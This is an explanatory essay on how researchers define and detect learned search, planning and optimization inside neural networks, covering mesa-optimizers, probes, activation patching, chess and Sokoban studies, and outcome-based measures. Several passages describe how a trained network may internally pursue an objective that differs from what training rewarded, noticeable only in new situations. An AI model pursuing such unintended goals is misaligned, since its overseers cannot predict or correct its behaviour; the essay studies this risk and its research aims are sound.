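# What counts as learned search or planning inside a neural network

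## Tables, rules, trained shortcuts and search: what has to be told apart

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. Some networks play chess or solve puzzles so well that they seem to think ahead. When such a network picks a good move, it may have gone through possibilities to find it, or it may have used a stored answer or a fast rule learned in training. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes look-ahead or search from a vast collection of heuristics or memorized data.

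Researchers disagree about what would settle whether a network has learned to search or plan, and much of the disagreement is over words. Search, in the broad sense, means computing a choice at run time by considering possibilities and narrowing them by some standard. Planning means choosing a present action because of the predicted consequences of future actions. Most rival definitions add a requirement to one of these or drop one. The question also matters in practice because, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a network that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning may pursue goals other than the ones its training rewarded.

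### How a network produces a move

A network computes in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as a chess position written as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results on. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are the network's activations. An ordinary forward pass uses the same number of layers for an easy position as for a hard one.

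A recurrent network can get round that limit, because it keeps some activations from one moment to the next and runs the same layers over them again. Each such run is a recurrent step. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built a network of this kind for puzzles, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It takes N recurrent steps for every move, so that its memory *s* changes from one move to the next by

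*s*ₜ = *f*( … *f*( *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ ) … , *i*ₜ ), with N uses of *f*,

where *i*ₜ is the encoded picture of the board and *f* is the whole stack of layers. The best-known version has three layers and three steps, which puts nine layers of computation behind each move.

The final output is usually a policy, a value or both. A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and a network that computes one is a policy network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, as taking a single board state and assigning a probability to every legal move. A value is a forecast of the total reward a player will receive from the present situation onward. In chess, this is the likely result of the game.

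A forward model takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. The rules of chess, written as a program, are a perfect forward model. Researchers call a network's internal representation a world model when the results of actions can be predicted from it.

Forward models also mark the main divide within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, sets out both sides. A model-based learner estimates the probability P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′, and the average reward R(*s*) in each situation. It computes values from these when it needs them. A model-free learner skips both estimates and adjusts its values, or its policy, directly from the rewards it has met. For the best possible policy,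 the values obey

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum runs over the situations *s*′ that may follow and the maximum over the actions *a*′ available there. In words, an action is worth the reward now plus the worth of the best action afterwards, averaged over where the first action may lead and shrunk by a factor γ for delay. A model-based system unrolls this formula into a tree of possible futures at the moment of choice. A model-free system already has its estimate of Q, or a ready policy, and simply uses it.

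The labels "model-free" and "model-based" describe how a system learns and what its designers built in, but not what happens inside a network after training. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with a model-free method and asked whether it might still plan.

### Five machines in a small maze

A maze small enough to work through by hand shows how these possibilities differ. The player goes left or right at each of three forks, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 exits. Each exit holds a prize worth 0 to 9, which gives 10⁸ (100 million) possible layouts. The player sees all eight prizes on a map before starting. The best route leads to the largest prize, or to the leftmost of the tied exits if there is a tie. Here are five machines that could play.

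1. The table has 10⁸ entries, one for each layout, and each entry is the best route. The machine finds the entry and follows it.
2. The half-total rule adds up the prizes to the left of the fork and the prizes to the right, then turns toward the half with the larger total. It repeats this at the next two forks.
3. The trained network takes in the eight prizes and puts out a route in one forward pass. Its makers trained it on sample layouts with the right answers attached.
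4. The route lister writes out all eight routes, scores each by the prize at its end and takes the highest.
5. The knockout program starts from the exits and works backward, as in a tennis tournament. It compares the two prizes behind each of the last four forks and passes the larger one back, then compares the four winners in pairs, then the last two. That is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. It notes which side won at each fork and never lists a whole route.

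With the prizes 9, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, the left half totals 9 and the right half 12, so the half-total rule turns right and gets 3, although 9 was available. The knockout program is left with 9, 0, 3, 3 after the first round, 9 and 3 after the second, and 9 after the last, so its route turns left at every fork. The half-total rule is a heuristic, a rule that uses features of the situation to choose an action without working out the consequences. It takes little computation and is often right. Daw illustrates tree search with a rat in a smaller maze, with two forks on each path and the prizes 5, 0, 0, 1. The half-total rule would collect the 5 there, just as a full search would, so a test made up of such mazes would not distinguish the two.

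The table, the route lister and the knockout program agree on all hundred million layouts. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, the abstract mapping from everything a system has perceived to what it does, from the agent program, the concrete thing that computes that mapping. These three machines share an agent function but have different agent programs, so a record of moves alone could not rule out the table.

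Size can sometimes rule out a lookup table. It doesn't for the maze, where a table needs three bits per route, or about 40 megabytes in all, which fits on any phone. But a lookup table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries according to *Intelligent Agents*, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. So nobody seriously thinks a chess network is one complete table. A mixture of stored fragments and heuristics is much more plausible. Even when a table is small enough to store, it has to be filled in. The obvious way to do that for the maze is to run the route lister a hundred million times, which means the search still happened, but earlier. Daw makes a similar point about animals and machines that store the results of old searches and reuse them, and suggests that the line between model-based and model-free may then be fuzzy or false.

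The difference between the route lister and the knockout program is easy to misplace. Neither does less work, since finding the largest of eight scores also takes seven comparisons. They differ in what they hold along the way. The route lister has eight complete candidates in memory, while the knockout program only ever has the best prize obtainable from some part of the maze. It is Daw's formula in its barest form: with certain outcomes, no delay factor and rewards only at the exits, a fork is worth whatever its better branch is worth. (In bigger problems, where many routes run through the same places, working backward does save labour. The work then grows in proportion to the number of situations and the depth, and not exponentially with depth.)

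The knockout program searches in the broad sense, but not under a definition that requires whole candidate plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) lists four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the state each action leads to, a heuristic function for choosing which states to expand, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. The route lister has all four, though its heuristic is simply to expand everything. The knockout program has states, transitions and values, but it never has a set of finished plans to choose from. A network might well have learned a program like this.

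The remaining case, the trained network, is harder to classify. Suppose its makers trained it on a million random layouts, about one per cent of the total. When it gives a right answer on a fresh layout, it is then almost never repeating a stored answer to that same layout. But training might have produced the half-total rule with a few corrections, a knockout spread over several layers, or an unnamed mix of methods. We can't tell which from the training data. Such a network is an amortized policy, meaning that training has taught it to output in one quick pass what a slower search would have found.

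Leela is a real case of a network trained to imitate search. In normal play, an external program runs Monte Carlo tree search around the network. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and visits promising moves more often, guided at first by the network's move probabilities. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the network then learns from the search. Training lowers −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), where π(*a*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a* and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave that move. This sum is smallest when the two sets of numbers match, so the network learns to predict the outcome of a search that it does not run. Guez and colleagues consider the extreme case, a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. People's answers to that question predict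 fairly well which definition they will favour.

### Why Sokoban and chess

Most of the experiments use one of two games. One is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved, and this can happen long before the last move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a playing area of 8 × 8 squares with four boxes and four targets, which is the standard size in this research.

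Researchers chose Sokoban because its pushes can be irreversible. In a game where mistakes can be undone, a player with decent habits can succeed by trial and error, but in Sokoban an early push can ruin a level in a way that shows only many moves later. Bush and colleagues note that the puzzle is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. That result concerns boards of every size, so it proves little about an 8 × 8 board. It matters more for the experiments that programs can generate an almost unlimited number of new levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained on 900,000 levels and tested on others, so memorization is a poor explanation of success.

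Another attraction of chess is that people have been writing search programs for it since the beginning of computing. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, follows one design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In this design, a search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. Jenner and colleagues argue that because engineers know how to build look-ahead by hand, they know what to look for in a network that may have learned it. The network they study, Leela's policy network, was also built for real play, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with the external search switched off and one forward pass per position.

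Strong play alone doesn't show that a network looks ahead, because a good heuristic is enough for many chess positions. The experimenter needs positions where the shortcut fails, as it does on 9, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, removed those that a smaller, weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500. They claim look-ahead only for certain positions.

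### Probes and causal interventions

A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does for given inputs, while a mechanistic criterion depends on the computation inside it. Researchers rely on two tools to apply the mechanistic criterion.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. In the usual linear version, each possible answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the highest score wins. Bush and colleagues, for example, trained probes to read from the activations at one square of a Sokoban board the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. However, a probe may compute the fact itself. In the maze, a linear probe could read the total of the left half straight from the eight prizes, because a total is a weighted sum, so finding that total in the activations would be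 little evidence that the network had computed it. No weighted sum of the prizes gives the *largest* prize in the left half exactly, so if a probe reads it well from the activations and badly from the raw prizes, the network has probably computed it. Bush and colleagues make this comparison by training a second set of probes on the raw board.

A probe may read a fact from a network's activations even if that fact plays no part in the network's decision. To test whether it does, a researcher can make a causal intervention, which means removing, replacing or adding to activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a maze network relies on "largest prize on the left: 9", then overwriting the 9 with a 1 should send it to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues did the equivalent in Sokoban, making the smallest change to the activations that lifts a probe's score to a chosen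 level. Their probe for the next box that the agent would move read fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) of 74, but editing the activations along that probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The probe for the directions of box pushes had an F1 score of 86, and editing along it worked in 49 per cent of cases. Jenner and colleagues use another kind of intervention, activation patching. They run the network on one chess position and copy in a few activations from a run on a slightly altered position. If the preferred move changes, those activations carried something that the network used.

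### Five families of definition

The rival definitions of search and planning fall into five families.

- On the narrowest reading, search is a process that generates several options, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best, and some writers add that the system must represent its objective explicitly.
- A much wider family leaves the process aside and counts a system as an optimizer if it reliably reaches a certain outcome from many starting points, which lets the maze table in.
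- Guez and colleagues treat planning as a profile of behaviour: coping with new combinations, learning from little data, and gaining from thinking steps, the extra rounds of computation that a network gets before it must act.
- Retargetability is the property that an engineer can point a system's problem-solving at a new goal by changing only the part that specifies the goal, much as the goal-based taxi program in *Intelligent Agents* needs only the name of a new destination.
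- For Bush and colleagues an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts under their influence, and they look for evidence of all this inside the network.

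## Search as generating and evaluating options

The narrow reading of search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The search space is the set of options, which may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. Some process inside the system scores them against an objective, which has to be present in the system itself and not only in its designer's mind. The route lister in the maze meets all these conditions because it lists eight routes, scores them, and has a line of code that reads the prize at each exit. The table of best routes meets none of them, although it makes the same moves.

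Training is also an optimizer on this definition, because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, taking *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*. Each has its own objective, and the two have to agree only in situations that came up in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It may end up searching for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it meets a blue door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still uses "mesa-optimizer" for a model that searches for a good answer by planning instead of memorizing a good output for each situation. That version leaves out "explicitly represented", the hardest part of the definition to apply.

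### The case for looking inside

Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. This distinction matters because an observer can fit an objective to any behaviour. For example, a brick perfectly maximizes the objective "score 1 for doing exactly what this brick does, and 0 otherwise". An objective fitted from outside like this predicts nothing new. In a system that searches, the objective helps to produce the behaviour, so knowing it helps us predict what the system will do in untried situations. If the maze contains a prize of 12, when earlier prizes went no higher than 9, the table has no entry for the layout, but the route lister still compares 12 with the other prizes.

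They also argue that training will sometimes favour networks that search. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of possibilities, so picking one of eight routes takes three bits. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) of its bits on making a network that does *x* bits of search for itself at run time. It then has to spread the remainder over all N situations, and each situation gets

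(P − *f*(*x*)) / N + *x*.

The best *x* maximizes this quantity. Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and training a network that can do 10 bits of search uses 500 of those bits. With ten situations, rules tuned in training give 1,000/10 = 100 bits each, and the searching network gives 500/10 + 10 = 60. With a thousand situations, the rules give 1 bit each and the searching network gives 10.5. One more bit of run-time search is worth adding if it takes fewer than N bits of training to produce.

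Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that no two situations have anything in common, because heuristics work well when situations resemble each other, as chess positions do.

They also argue that training may favor search because a searching program can be short. A program that can find its way through any maze is fairly short compared with a list of every turn through a large one. A training process biased toward simple networks might therefore produce the searching program even if it trains on only one maze. But short programs can be slow to run. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't run the same layer twice while it produces a single output. If a search needs to evaluate positions at five successive stages, the network has to learn the evaluator five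 times, in different layers, which loses much of the saving in length.

The definition is also unsettled. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues explain that they are worried about systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search is enough to give a system a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network might pursue a coherent objective without search, or use search without having a coherent objective. They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a particular network is one.

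### Selection and control

In his 2019 reply, *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, finds out how good each one is, and needs to get only its final choice right. His example is simulated annealing, a standard method that builds a candidate solution, scores it, and tries again. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by its sensors along a single path and can't undo a turn. *Control vs Selection*, a post on the same distinction, contrasts the missile with a device that teleports its owner to any point in space and back, so that the owner can find the target by checking places.

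The missile is an awkward case for the 2019 definition. It has a world model and an explicit objective, but it isn't an optimizer under that definition because it never compares alternatives. Demski imagines that it has a simple model of its target's location, with an objective represented in that model, and calculates its course by formula. (He isn't sure that real missiles do this.) A trained network could easily work the same way. A chess program is a controller in its game, where every move counts, and a selector inside, where it examines many moves before playing one. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to make a powerful controller, but he suspects that systems become "agent-like" with something less than that.

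The distinction between the two kinds blurs as checking an option takes more computation. If checking takes no computation, a program can check every option and take the best. If even one check would take too much computation, it has to output an option unchecked, which is pure control. In between, it has to choose well what to check next. Demski classes that skill as control, because the program can't recover the computation each check uses.

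He doesn't think this criterion settles every case, though. He considers game-tree search clearly selection, even though it only estimates a move's quality from later positions, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He then tries distinguishing the two by whether only the end result matters or every step along the way, but finds that this misclassifies natural selection. He ends by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. If so, the question of whether a network searches will sometimes have no yes-or-no answer.

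### Proposing and promoting

Oliver Sourbut's definition in *Deliberation Everywhere* is less demanding. A system deliberates if it generates candidate proposals, promotes some and demotes others by some criterion, and turns the outcome into action. A system with only one candidate just reacts, as a thermostat does. Deliberation requires neither an explicit objective nor predictions of what the candidates would lead to. By this definition, natural selection deliberates, since mutation supplies variants and survival promotes some of them. Climbing plants also deliberate, because their shoots try out several routes and the plant grows along those with light and support, though Demski groups plants with very complex thermostats.

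Trained networks pass this test too easily. Sourbut accepts that any agent with a fixed list of actions deliberates "in a very basic way", because it scores the actions and takes one. He also accepts that a similar case could be made for an image classifier. By that standard, Leela's policy network deliberates by giving every legal move a probability. So does the half-total rule in the maze, although it is only a heuristic. Sourbut adds that designers built the proposing and promoting into such systems. He leaves open whether any artificial system has learned to deliberate.

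Sourbut's account is more useful for showing why good proposals matter. In gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, each step computes the small change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest, then applies it. Sourbut classes this as a reaction because there is only one candidate. Natural selection tries enormous numbers of candidates and uses far more resources, but in his judgement does about equally well. So the number of options a system evaluates is a poor measure of how effective it is.

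Researchers still use loose tests for search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, claim to have found search in HUGINN-0125, a language model that repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each of the four answers after each of 30 passes. The probabilities usually started nearly even and then concentrated on one answer. In 32 per cent of cases, one answer became the clear favourite and another later overtook it. When asked what starfish are, the model first gave "fish" the highest probability and later "echinoderm". In 72 per cent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye also report that the model was 34 per cent more accurate in cases with a switch than in the rest, and that the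 probabilities took 54 per cent more passes to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were absurd.

This resembles a search, but the options were already in the question, and Cui and Ye observed only how the probabilities changed. A network that gradually picks up evidence, first from similar words and later from facts, would show the same change in the most probable answer without evaluating and rejecting any answer. Cui and Ye varied the questions but didn't intervene on the activations, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also gives no evidence of an objective inside the model.

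### Searches that never list a solution

Some procedures that most people would call search fit the 2019 definition badly. The knockout program in the maze, for example, uses backward induction, which means working backward from the end. It isn't an optimizer if the elements of a search space must be whole plans, but it can be counted as one if we describe it as seven small searches, each over two branches. Demski's view of game-tree search supports this description, because the quality of a move in a game tree also comes from comparisons further down the tree.

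But the half-total rule also compares two branches at every fork. The knockout program compares the best prize that the player could actually get on each side, while the rule compares totals that the player will never get. Search differs from a heuristic here because its scores follow from the consequences of each option. Defining search as only listing and scoring options leaves out this condition.

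Gradient descent holds one candidate at a time and improves it. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer, Demski as selection, and Sourbut as a string of reactions. They all know how gradient descent works and disagree only about what to call it, so better tools for looking inside networks wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

To find a number between 1 and 1,000 by binary search, a program checks whether it is above 500, then whether it is above 250 or 750, and so on. Ten checks are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The program proposes no number until only one is left, and it never scores any. Yet each check halves the possibilities, which is how Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization.

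People often search in still less direct ways. NicholasKees and janus give the example of planning a long trip, which almost always involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A chess player may look for threats, because every successful plan has to deal with them. The player then considers threats rather than sequences of moves, and may solve part of the problem without referring to the overall goal. Master players also remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, which gives them an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. If a network compresses its options in a similar way, those options may look nothing like moves or routes.

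If a researcher trains a probe to find candidate moves and it finds none, the result shows only that the network doesn't hold candidates in a form that this probe can read. A positive result can also mislead. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes that predicted "king safety" from activations of the chess program AlphaZero, and suggest that such a probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

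If any narrowing of possibilities counted as search, an image classifier would be searching, because it narrows an enormous range of possible pictures, layer by layer, to a single label. NicholasKees and janus doubt that this is what anyone means by internal optimization.

### Ten substeps

A sequel to their post, written mostly in 2022 and published in February 2024, starts from this problem. Its author compares gradient descent, binary search and a method that generates options at random and prunes them, and breaks these methods down into ten kinds of step.

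| Substep | What happens |
|---|---|
| Generating | New options come in |
| Eliminating | Options drop out |
| Evaluating | Options get scores |
| Comparing | Options get a ranking, without explicit scores |
| Modifying | Some properties of the options change |
| Merging | A smaller set replaces a larger one, using only properties already present |
| Splitting | A larger set replaces a smaller one, as merging in reverse |
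| Thinking | The options stay the same, but the treatment of the input changes |
| Rearranging | The options stay the same, but their order or grouping changes |
| Selecting | Only some options go forward, or one becomes the final choice |

The route lister generates routes, evaluates them and selects one. The knockout program can work by comparing and eliminating options, without scoring whole routes. Gradient descent repeatedly modifies its current solution.

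The author builds a general definition from this list. A search starts with some options, which may be actions, outcomes or points in between, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets of options, and stops when it has chosen a single action. The author believes this definition covers everything one could reasonably call search, but is useless because it is so broad that it gives an experimenter nothing specific to look for. The steps also aren't clearly distinct, since merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. And many procedures that fit the definition have no consistent objective, so a researcher who found one might learn nothing about the network's goals.

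One proposal is to look for substeps, such as evaluating or modifying options, instead of search as a whole, because substeps are easier to define. After finding one, a researcher could look for the steps that supply its inputs or use its outputs, and track how they come together during training.

That is a sensible way to organize the work, but treating a single substep as strong evidence of search goes too far. A network that only forecasts who will win a chess game evaluates without searching, and so does the half-total rule. The connections between steps are much better evidence. Finding a score inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose among options, but if a researcher lowers one option's score and the network switches to another option, that does.

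### What "explicitly represented" could require

The 2019 definition also requires an objective, and none of the substeps is one. In a hand-written program, the objective is easy to find. NicholasKees and janus give the examples of Monte Carlo tree search, where it is an evaluation function, and A*, a standard route-finding method, where it is the location of the destination. They write that we don't know what kind of object to expect in learned search.

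The knockout program shows how little there might be to the representation of an objective. It contains no statement that large prizes are good, only a "greater than" sign, and with "less than" in its place it would find the smallest prize just as reliably. In ordinary code, one such sign can serve for all seven comparisons. A network that had learned the same procedure might have the equivalent of that sign in seven places among its weights, and an engineer would have to change them all. Such a network seems to represent its objective, because every choice it makes depends on that objective, but the representation doesn't seem explicit, because no single part of the network stands for the goal. Demski raises the same possibility for complicated relatives of the thermostat, in which many sensors and actuators interact and the target has no single location.

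Probes are of limited use here. A probe learns to read a fact from cases in which the fact differs. If training has fixed the objective in the weights, it is the same in every case, and there is nothing for the probe to learn from. (A goal that arrives with the input is another matter.)

On a more workable, causal reading, a network explicitly represents its objective if changing some limited part of the network changes which options it selects without changing the options or its predictions about them. This is a demanding standard, close to retargetability. It would exclude the network with seven scattered signs unless an engineer could find and change them together.

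### Tests on language models

An informal experiment from the GPT-4 era avoided these difficulties by defining search simply as computing a value for each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest value (the argmax). The experimenter gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo short lists such as A (2, [3, 2, 1]), B (0, [2, 1, 3]) and C (1, [2, 3, 1]). The number before the brackets is the position of the digit to read, counting from zero, so the values are 1, 2 and 3 and the right answer is C.

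Both models did much better when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer at once, GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't do the task. GPT-4-turbo could to some extent, but only if the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out the values as it read. Both failed when the instructions came after the list. But with that order, GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble reading the right digit from a single pair, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing candidates. The experimenter ran the test and wrote it up in a day, on models that are now outdated. The test was also limited because a right answer doesn't show that the model computed a value for each losing candidate.

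*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports a much more careful test of hidden computation, though it tests path-finding rather than taking an argmax. The test uses star graphs, in which several chains of equal length run outward from one central point. The model receives the links and the name of one end point, and must name the first point on the chain that leads there. The chains look alike from the centre, so guessing from local features doesn't help, and the researchers can lengthen the chains to require more steps.

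A small transformer trained from scratch reached three steps. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning (further training on the task). GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. A model "reached" a number of steps if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of chains, which is far short of mastery.

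The limit seems to come mostly from what models can discover during training. Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five could handle up to eight. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path backward solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. Earlier experimenters had also trained small transformers to handle at least 15 hidden steps by mixing easy and hard problems.

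Xu and colleagues measured the small transformer's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from different parts of its input. The network spread its attention about evenly over the chains when it failed, but when it succeeded with three or more chains, it concentrated on the links between the target and the centre. This suggests that it starts at the target and traces its way back. Tracing back involves no choice on a star graph, because each point on a chain has only one neighbour nearer the centre. If the network does this, it picks the right first step because of where the path leads, which Xu and colleagues call planning. But it would never generate a second option or score any, so it wouldn't be searching under the 2019 definition.

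## Optimization defined by the outcomes a system brings about

Some writers define optimization by what happens in the world while a system runs, regardless of how the system produces it. For them, it is enough that a network names the right first step on a star graph, whether it traced the path backward or used a method nobody has thought of.

One argument for defining optimization by outcomes is that people lose to a chess engine just as badly if the engine is a lookup table. Another is that an outcome is often easier to predict than the steps toward it. A beginner can't predict Leela's moves but can predict who will win. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues for describing a system in terms of optimization rather than mechanism when we can no longer follow its steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final result. Behaviour is also easier to study than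 a network's internal workings. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept that reverse-engineering a network might tell us more about its goals, but they consider that field too young and behavioural methods more practical for now.

### A small target and a wide basin

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the best-known definition of this kind. An optimizing system is one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. Physicists and mathematicians call such a target set an attractor.

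One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and gives it the error score (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is exactly 2. The slope of that score is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The program subtracts a small multiple of the slope from its guess, then repeats. With a first guess of 1 and a multiple of 0.05 (Flint uses 0.001, which takes far more steps), the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.2. The next three guesses are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.354, and it converges from there. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

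Flint's program doesn't reach 1.414 from every first guess, although he writes that the guess can be any number. From −1 it goes to −1.414, from 0 it doesn't move because the slope is zero, and from 100, with his step size, the numbers grow toward infinity. So the basin has edges, as he says every basin does.

The definition covers more than programs. Builders, their site and their materials together form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A tree with its soil and air is also an optimizing system, since it regrows after losing a branch. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

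Flint says that a network that recognizes faces in a single forward pass is not an optimizing system. By the same reasoning, neither is Leela's policy network on its own. But the network, the board and a weak opponent together move from many positions to the few in which Leela has won, and they would usually still get there if somebody removed one of Leela's pawns.

In the maze, meeting the condition about disturbances depends on whether the machine looks at the map again, not on whether it searches. Suppose somebody rearranges the prizes after the player has passed the first fork. A machine that fixed its whole route at the start, whether by the knockout program or the table, will walk on to an exit that may now hold nothing. If the knockout program runs again at each fork, it gets the best of the four exits still within reach. The table can do the same with 10,000 extra entries for the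 last four prizes and 100 for the last two.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's measure concerns the size of the target that a system hits, rather than its recovery from disturbances. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. The optimization power of an outcome, in bits, is then

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes).

In a maze with eight exits and a single largest prize, reaching that prize scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, whichever machine does it. Reaching the second-best exit scores 2 bits, because two of the eight exits are at least that good. On the layout 9, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, the half-total rule ends up with a 3. Five of the eight exits are at least that good, so the rule scores −log₂(5/8) ≈ 0.68 bits.

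This formula assumes that all outcomes would be equally likely without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for instance if nobody acts. The result depends heavily on the default chosen. If the default player turns left nine times out of ten, reaching the leftmost exit when it is best takes 0.46 bits, and reaching the rightmost when it is best takes almost 10. One reader of the post gave the example of two adjacent buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns far more optimization power to pressing the first.

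Yudkowsky's readers had raised a similar complaint, that his measure ignores how many attempts a process needed. He replied to a related comment that he wasn't trying to measure effort. That is a fair defence, but it also means the measure can't be used to tell whether a network searches, since the maze table scores 3 bits without comparing anything.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome. But then adding a far worse outcome to the list can push a system's score toward zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The post does not arrive at a satisfactory measure.

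### The bottle cap

As Daniel Filan explains in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, his 2018 bottle cap objection applies to any definition on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved with the system intact than with it missing or randomly scrambled. Far more water stays in a bottle with the cap on than without it, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan also gives the example of the liver. People without a working liver earn very little, but it would be odd to say the liver works to increase its owner's income.

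Flint answers the bottle cap example with a perturbation test, which the cap fails for the same reason as the satellite. If somebody moves a water molecule outside the bottle, the molecule has no tendency to go back in. The target set, with all the water inside, is also no smaller than the set of starting points, so the system doesn't move toward a smaller set of states.

His reply about the liver is that Filan has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The optimizing system is a person trying to make money together with the surrounding economy. In general, there is no answer to which part of such a system does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. By the same reasoning, a bottle cap can also be part of an optimizing system, if the system includes the bottle and a careful owner who refills it after a spill, even though the cap itself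 hasn't changed. This reply is a problem for anyone studying neural networks, because a network is also just one part of a larger system, and they want to know whether that part optimizes.

Flint also grades systems by how easily a tiny change can move the target set. Changing a few memory cells in a robot that carries a vase can send the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of its valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells. The ball still counts as an optimizing system, because Flint uses this as a scale and not a requirement. *Defining optimization* lists such cases as "boring optimization", since most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system robust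 to many more disturbances than gravity does.

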